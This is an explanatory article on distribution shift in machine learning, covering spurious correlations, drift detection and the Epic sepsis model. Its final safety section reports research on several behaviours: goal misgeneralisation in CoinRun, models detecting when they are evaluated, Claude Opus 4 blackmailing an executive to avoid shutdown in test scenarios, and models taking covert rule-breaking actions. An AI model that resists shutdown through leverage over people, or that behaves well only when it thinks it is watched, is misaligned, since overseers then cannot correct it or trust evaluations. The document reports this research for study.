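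*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly suggests that methods of this type suit spurious correlations that are simple and change strongly between domains. A correlation is spurious if an input feature, such as a digit's colour, is linked to the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Subtle changes in many features at once are harder to handle. Even with coloured digits, the benefit was small. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% test accuracy and ERM 69%. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91% and ERM 90%.

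Group labels are often unavailable, so researchers have looked for ways to infer them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed perturbation to each training input once the network is trained. Predictions flip far more often for examples that break a spurious correlation, because the network has fitted these examples individually instead of by a shared rule. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds with altered backgrounds, rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

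Small groups also make it hard to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case with only two minority examples for choosing a model. A long search over settings can then find a model that classifies both correctly by chance but generalises badly. Small groups also caused problems for Group DRO in the study.

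### Why importance weights fade in deep networks

Group DRO weights some examples more than others, and Koh and colleagues had to stop training early for it to work. Byrd and Lipton had found the reason in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained several types of network with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough training, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

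Weights matter when a model has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, as Shimodaira's straight line did. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it faces no such trade-off. For the usual classification loss, an example that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin m contributes a loss of about e^(−m). With a weight of w, its loss is

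w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin, or about 5.5 for a weight of 256. This amount stays fixed while the margins keep growing during training, so it matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes this effect in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

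This also explains why L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. It stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. The drawback of using L2 regularisation is that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the shift. The correction may still be needed even though its effect fades, because a model that fits the training data perfectly can still be inaccurate in use.

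### Accuracy on the line

If special training methods seldom help, developers may do better to improve ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It measured each model's accuracy on data from the training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one against the other on a probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%.

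On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a line,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy with shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy without shift) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet-V2, a new test set that imitates the ImageNet collection of photographs, and 98.4% for FMoW. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, so the shift still did harm, but the models that did best without it also did best with it.

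The pattern had exceptions. On iWildCam, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear pattern reveals a flaw in the benchmarks, whereas some researchers took it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A model that relies on a spurious correlation loses accuracy only if the correlation weakens or reverses in the test data. If the correlation persists, the shortcut raises accuracy both in and out of distribution, and the test cannot show whether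 a method has removed it. They derive conditions under which a test does reveal reliance on shortcuts, and prove that the strong positive relation between the two accuracies should then disappear. Most leading benchmarks still show it. Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who still need one.

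Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such failures inside existing test sets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for the subset of test examples on which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was lowest. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), so the remaining 23% must produce the positive overall trend. They also found negative correlations on about half of the CivilComments test set and 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, but on only 6% of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

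A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models they had not used to select it. The negative relation persisted, even when the new models had different architectures. The correlation was near zero for the hardest examples, so the subsets were not simply those examples. What all the subsets have in common is less clear. The X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (68%, against 61% overall), but many datasets lack the records needed for such an analysis. The full-set correlation remains valid for users whose cases resemble the full test set, but users whose cases resemble the subset could get worse results by choosing the model with the best overall accuracy.

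### Tabular data and concept shift

Most of these experiments use images, which usually contain most of the information that determines the label. Tables of personal or business records often omit important variables. If a table omits the region, for example, people of the same age, education and occupation may have different incomes in different places, so p(y|x) can change, as in Storkey's source component shift.

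In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that changes in p(y|x) dominated the natural shifts they studied in tabular datasets. Such changes are concept shift in the broad sense, which can include label shift. Unless the shift is purely a label shift, developers need either the missing variables or labels from the new setting to correct for it.

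*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a benchmark for shifts in tabular data. According to the paper, such data are common in credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but benchmarks with tabular shifts were scarce. One exception, Shifts 2.0, had five tasks, two of them tabular.

### What large-scale pretraining adds

Developers now often start from a model pretrained on a huge amount of web data. A common choice for images is CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). Such models have raised benchmark scores considerably. But the web contains sketches, paintings and perhaps the test images themselves, so the pretraining data may already include images from the domain that the benchmark holds out for testing.

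The same problem affects the search for hidden failures. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested pretrained vision-language models without further training, accuracy on their selected subsets rose with accuracy on the original data. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may be equally familiar or unfamiliar to the models.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much CLIP's performance depends on overlap between its training data and the test domains. They built a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches and paintings, and used it to filter a web dataset of 200 million images into collections containing only photographs or only renditions. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025)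 summarises the result as showing that domain contamination substantially affects performance.

Their own experiments suggest that similar images in the pretraining data are not enough. They trained CLIP-based models further on several domains and tested them on another, using five image datasets from DomainBed, an older benchmark suite. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment predicted it much better. Alignment is the similarity, before the further training, between the embedding of an image and that of its correct label (such as "a photo of a dog"). The table shows average accuracy on well-aligned and poorly aligned test images. The CLIPood method keeps the model close to its pretrained state, and the last row is for a model that also trained on examples from the test domain.

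| | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary further training made the model worse, apparently because it lost useful features. CLIPood did better, but its accuracy was almost 28 points lower on poorly aligned images than on well-aligned ones. Part of this drop occurred because the poorly aligned images are harder, since the model trained on the test domain also lost 15 points. CLIPood scored 6 points below that model on well-aligned images and 19 points below it on poorly aligned ones.

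Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and add few new features that generalise. Alignment partly measures whether CLIP could already recognise the image, so it can be used to find where further training fails, but not to explain why. The shortfall was largest for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the task most like iWildCam. CLIPood reached 58.5% on these, compared with 92.4% for the model trained on images from the test location.

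Larger vision-language models have also had trouble with spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models on questions selected to expose these errors, and the best model of the time answered only 37.9% correctly. Because the questions were selected this way, the score does not measure how often the errors occur in ordinary use.

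## What happens in deployed systems, and why it matters for safety

Unlike a benchmark, whose test set is fixed, a deployed system receives new data every day, and the distribution of that data can keep changing. Researchers call this concept drift.

Drift can be sudden, as when a lockdown changes what people buy within a week, or gradual, as when spammers slowly change their wording. It can also recur. Flu returns every winter, so a model trained on last winter's patients may work better this winter than one trained on patients from the summer. Barros, Santos and Barddal (2022) describe ensemble methods that reuse earlier classifiers when an old pattern comes back.

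A model can also cause drift. Suppose a hospital's software warns doctors about patients at risk of an infection, and the doctors treat them in time. The patients stay well, so the warnings look like false alarms in the records. A new model trained on these records would learn to classify such patients as safe.

### Detecting drift with labels

João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It tracks the error rate of a running model, so it needs the true label of each case soon after the prediction. After n cases with an error rate of p, the standard error is s = √(p(1 − p)/n). The detector stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. Its rules, as scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM* documents them, are:

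warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min,

drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min.

After a warning, the method saves new cases. If a drift signal follows, it trains a new model on them.

Suppose a model's best error rate was 10%, over its first 900 cases. The standard error s is then 1 percentage point, so the detector warns when p + s reaches 12% and signals drift at 13%. Since s is still about 1 point, the error rate p has to reach about 11% for a warning and 12% for a drift signal. If the model suddenly starts misclassifying 30% of new cases, the warning comes after about 47 of them and the drift signal after about 100.

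The error rate is an average over all cases since the last reset, so a long stable period makes the detector slower. After 9,000 stable cases, the same jump would take about 290 cases to detect. The detector can also miss a small change completely. If the error rate rose permanently from 10% to 11% after 900 cases, p + s would normally never reach 12%.

A rising error rate also doesn't prove that the model is outdated. The clinic's model labels everyone healthy, so its error rate equals the prevalence. The covariate shift raises the error rate from 10% to 16%, so DDM would signal drift even though the predicted probabilities are still correct. The concept shift makes those probabilities wrong but leaves the error rate at 10%, so DDM would miss it.

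### Detecting drift without labels

Labels often arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Many monitoring systems therefore compare the distribution of recent inputs, or of the model's outputs, with that of older data.

Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It labels 0.1% of patients positive in August and 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the patients must have changed. They proved that if p(x|y) is fixed and the confusion matrix is invertible, the class frequencies have changed exactly when the frequencies of the model's predictions have. Developers can therefore test for label shift by comparing only the predictions, which is much easier than comparing images with thousands of pixels. On handwritten digits, this test detected label shift almost as well as a test that used the true labels.

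These tests can't detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves the inputs unchanged. If 17% of patients at the second clinic still tested positive, but only 26% of those were sick instead of 47%, both the inputs and the outputs would look normal. The tests can also flag a harmless shift, such as the covariate shift in the clinic example.

### Eight prediction tasks during the pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied how well such alarms reflect actual harm. Lee used a company's sales records for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The models were trained on records from before February 2020, calibrated on records from February to July 2020 and tested on later records.

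The models used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the true label. Calibration sets a threshold so that coverage should be 90%, as long as the distribution does not change. The table shows six of the tasks. A positive change in accuracy means the model was more accurate after July. Entropy measures how uncertain the predictions are, so a negative change means the model became more confident.

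| Task | Coverage, February–July | Coverage, after July | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | +4.0 points | −1.98 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | +11.9 points | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | +1.0 points | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +13.1 points | +0.47 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | −8.7 points | +0.18 |
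| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.2 points | +0.03 |

Three standard shift tests detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (rank correlation of at most 0.19). For one of the tests, Lee counted any score above 0.002 as a shift, although the usual threshold is 0.1. Monitoring accuracy would not have helped either, because accuracy rose in the three worst cases. An alarm based on rising uncertainty would have missed the same three cases.

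The accuracy figures suggest that some of the lost coverage may come from overconfidence rather than from wrong answers, although Lee describes these models as confidently wrong. The method leaves a label out of the set if the combined probability of that label and all likelier ones exceeds the threshold. If a model gives its first choice a 98% probability, that choice can therefore be left out even when it is correct.

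The loss of coverage also depended on the type of model, even between two closely related decision-tree models, LightGBM and CatBoost. On the shipping conditions task, coverage fell by 71.6 points with LightGBM and 1.1 points with CatBoost. On the shipping point task, it fell by 18.5 points with LightGBM and 61.8 points with CatBoost. With LightGBM, the best predictor of a large loss was heavy reliance on a single input feature. In two of the worst tasks, this feature was the sales document number, which almost never repeats.

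In a comparison within 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points, so the large losses were not a normal effect of time. In a single run, retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points on shipping conditions but by only 2 on sales group. Nobody acted on these predictions, so the study can't show how using a model changes its data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed it on data from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

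In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, which is a test at a hospital that had not supplied training data. It covered 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

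The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

The two evaluations measured different things, so distribution shift may not be the only explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had responded. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that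 its definition was not the clinically useful one.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same model on 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and found that its measured performance depended heavily on which scores they included. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model uses clinicians' orders as inputs, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

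The choice of scores changed the AUROC by 0.40 without a change of hospital, which is more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. However, the 0.47 may be too low. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so they had few scores before then. The analysis used the highest score from each stay, and patients without sepsis may have had more chances to get a high one.

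Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence of a shift because they can use the same method everywhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from one study of nine hospitals, where the Epic sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

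Pure label shift cannot explain these differences. The AUROC compares the model's scores for patients with sepsis to its scores for patients without it, so it stays the same if only the proportions of the two groups change. Either the patients within each group differed between hospitals, or the hospitals recorded their data differently.

Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model across 11 sites. Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration averaged 0.79 in external tests, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.80, so moving a model to new hospitals doesn't always reduce its performance. The timing of the sepsis alerts was another problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two Texas emergency departments.

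Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold chosen at one hospital can be badly wrong elsewhere. Even with thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

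Local tuning may have caused some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model, its inputs and its training labels. Epic trained the new version using a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues scored both versions by this definition, which favours the new one. All four systems had tuned the new version, so the study could not measure how well it works without tuning.

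Alerts could also have affected the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore help make the patient count as a case, and the alert is then scored as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests this effect was small.

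Field studies like these show how well a model works in a particular place, but they rarely isolate the cause of a failure because patients, definitions, clinical routines and software often change together. Running two models silently on the same patients would remove the influence of the alerts. Wong and colleagues considered this the ideal design, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Isolating the effect of the shift would also require a comparable model trained on local data, as in the fairer WILDS comparisons.

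### The safety argument

Doctors can check a sepsis alert before they act on it. AI safety researchers worry more about distribution shift in systems that act with little supervision. Developers can test such a system only in situations they think of and can set up, but people then use it in others.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed distributional shift as one of five practical research problems. They worried that a system in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly and wrongly estimate that it is performing well. For example, a cleaning robot trained in offices might use methods that are dangerous in a factory, or a classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody refers the case to a doctor. Yang and colleagues also include performance under distribution shift in their definition of a reliable model.

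A system can also remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent to run and jump past obstacles, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

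The situations had changed but the rule for earning the reward had not, so this is similar to covariate shift. In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" produced the same behaviour and the same reward, so more training levels of the same kind could not have distinguished between them. This failure can be worse than an ordinary loss of skill, because a competent system pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working.

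Language models may be able to recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. A model that can make this distinction could behave well in every test and differently in deployment, even if the model itself stays the same.

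Lynch, Wright and colleagues found a difference of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. All the runs were tests, so these figures do not measure how often the model would use blackmail in deployment. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

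In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found causal evidence that models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. Training against covert actions reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across tests that differed from the training tasks. But the trained model also more often mentioned being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

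Broader training may partly answer the safety argument because it makes fewer situations unfamiliar. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Large-scale pretraining has also improved results on many distribution-shift benchmarks. However, the CoinRun researchers knew which feature to vary, while developers of a general-purpose system may not know which of its learned behaviors match the intended goal only by coincidence.

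Developers can also keep monitoring a system after release, when the data by definition come from the distribution it faces in use. Monitoring can reveal rare failures that testing would miss. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test with 1,000 cases has a 99% chance of missing it, but a million uses would produce about ten examples. Monitoring works best when failures are visible and reversible, and it depends on people acting on what they find. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model, according to Epic's figures.
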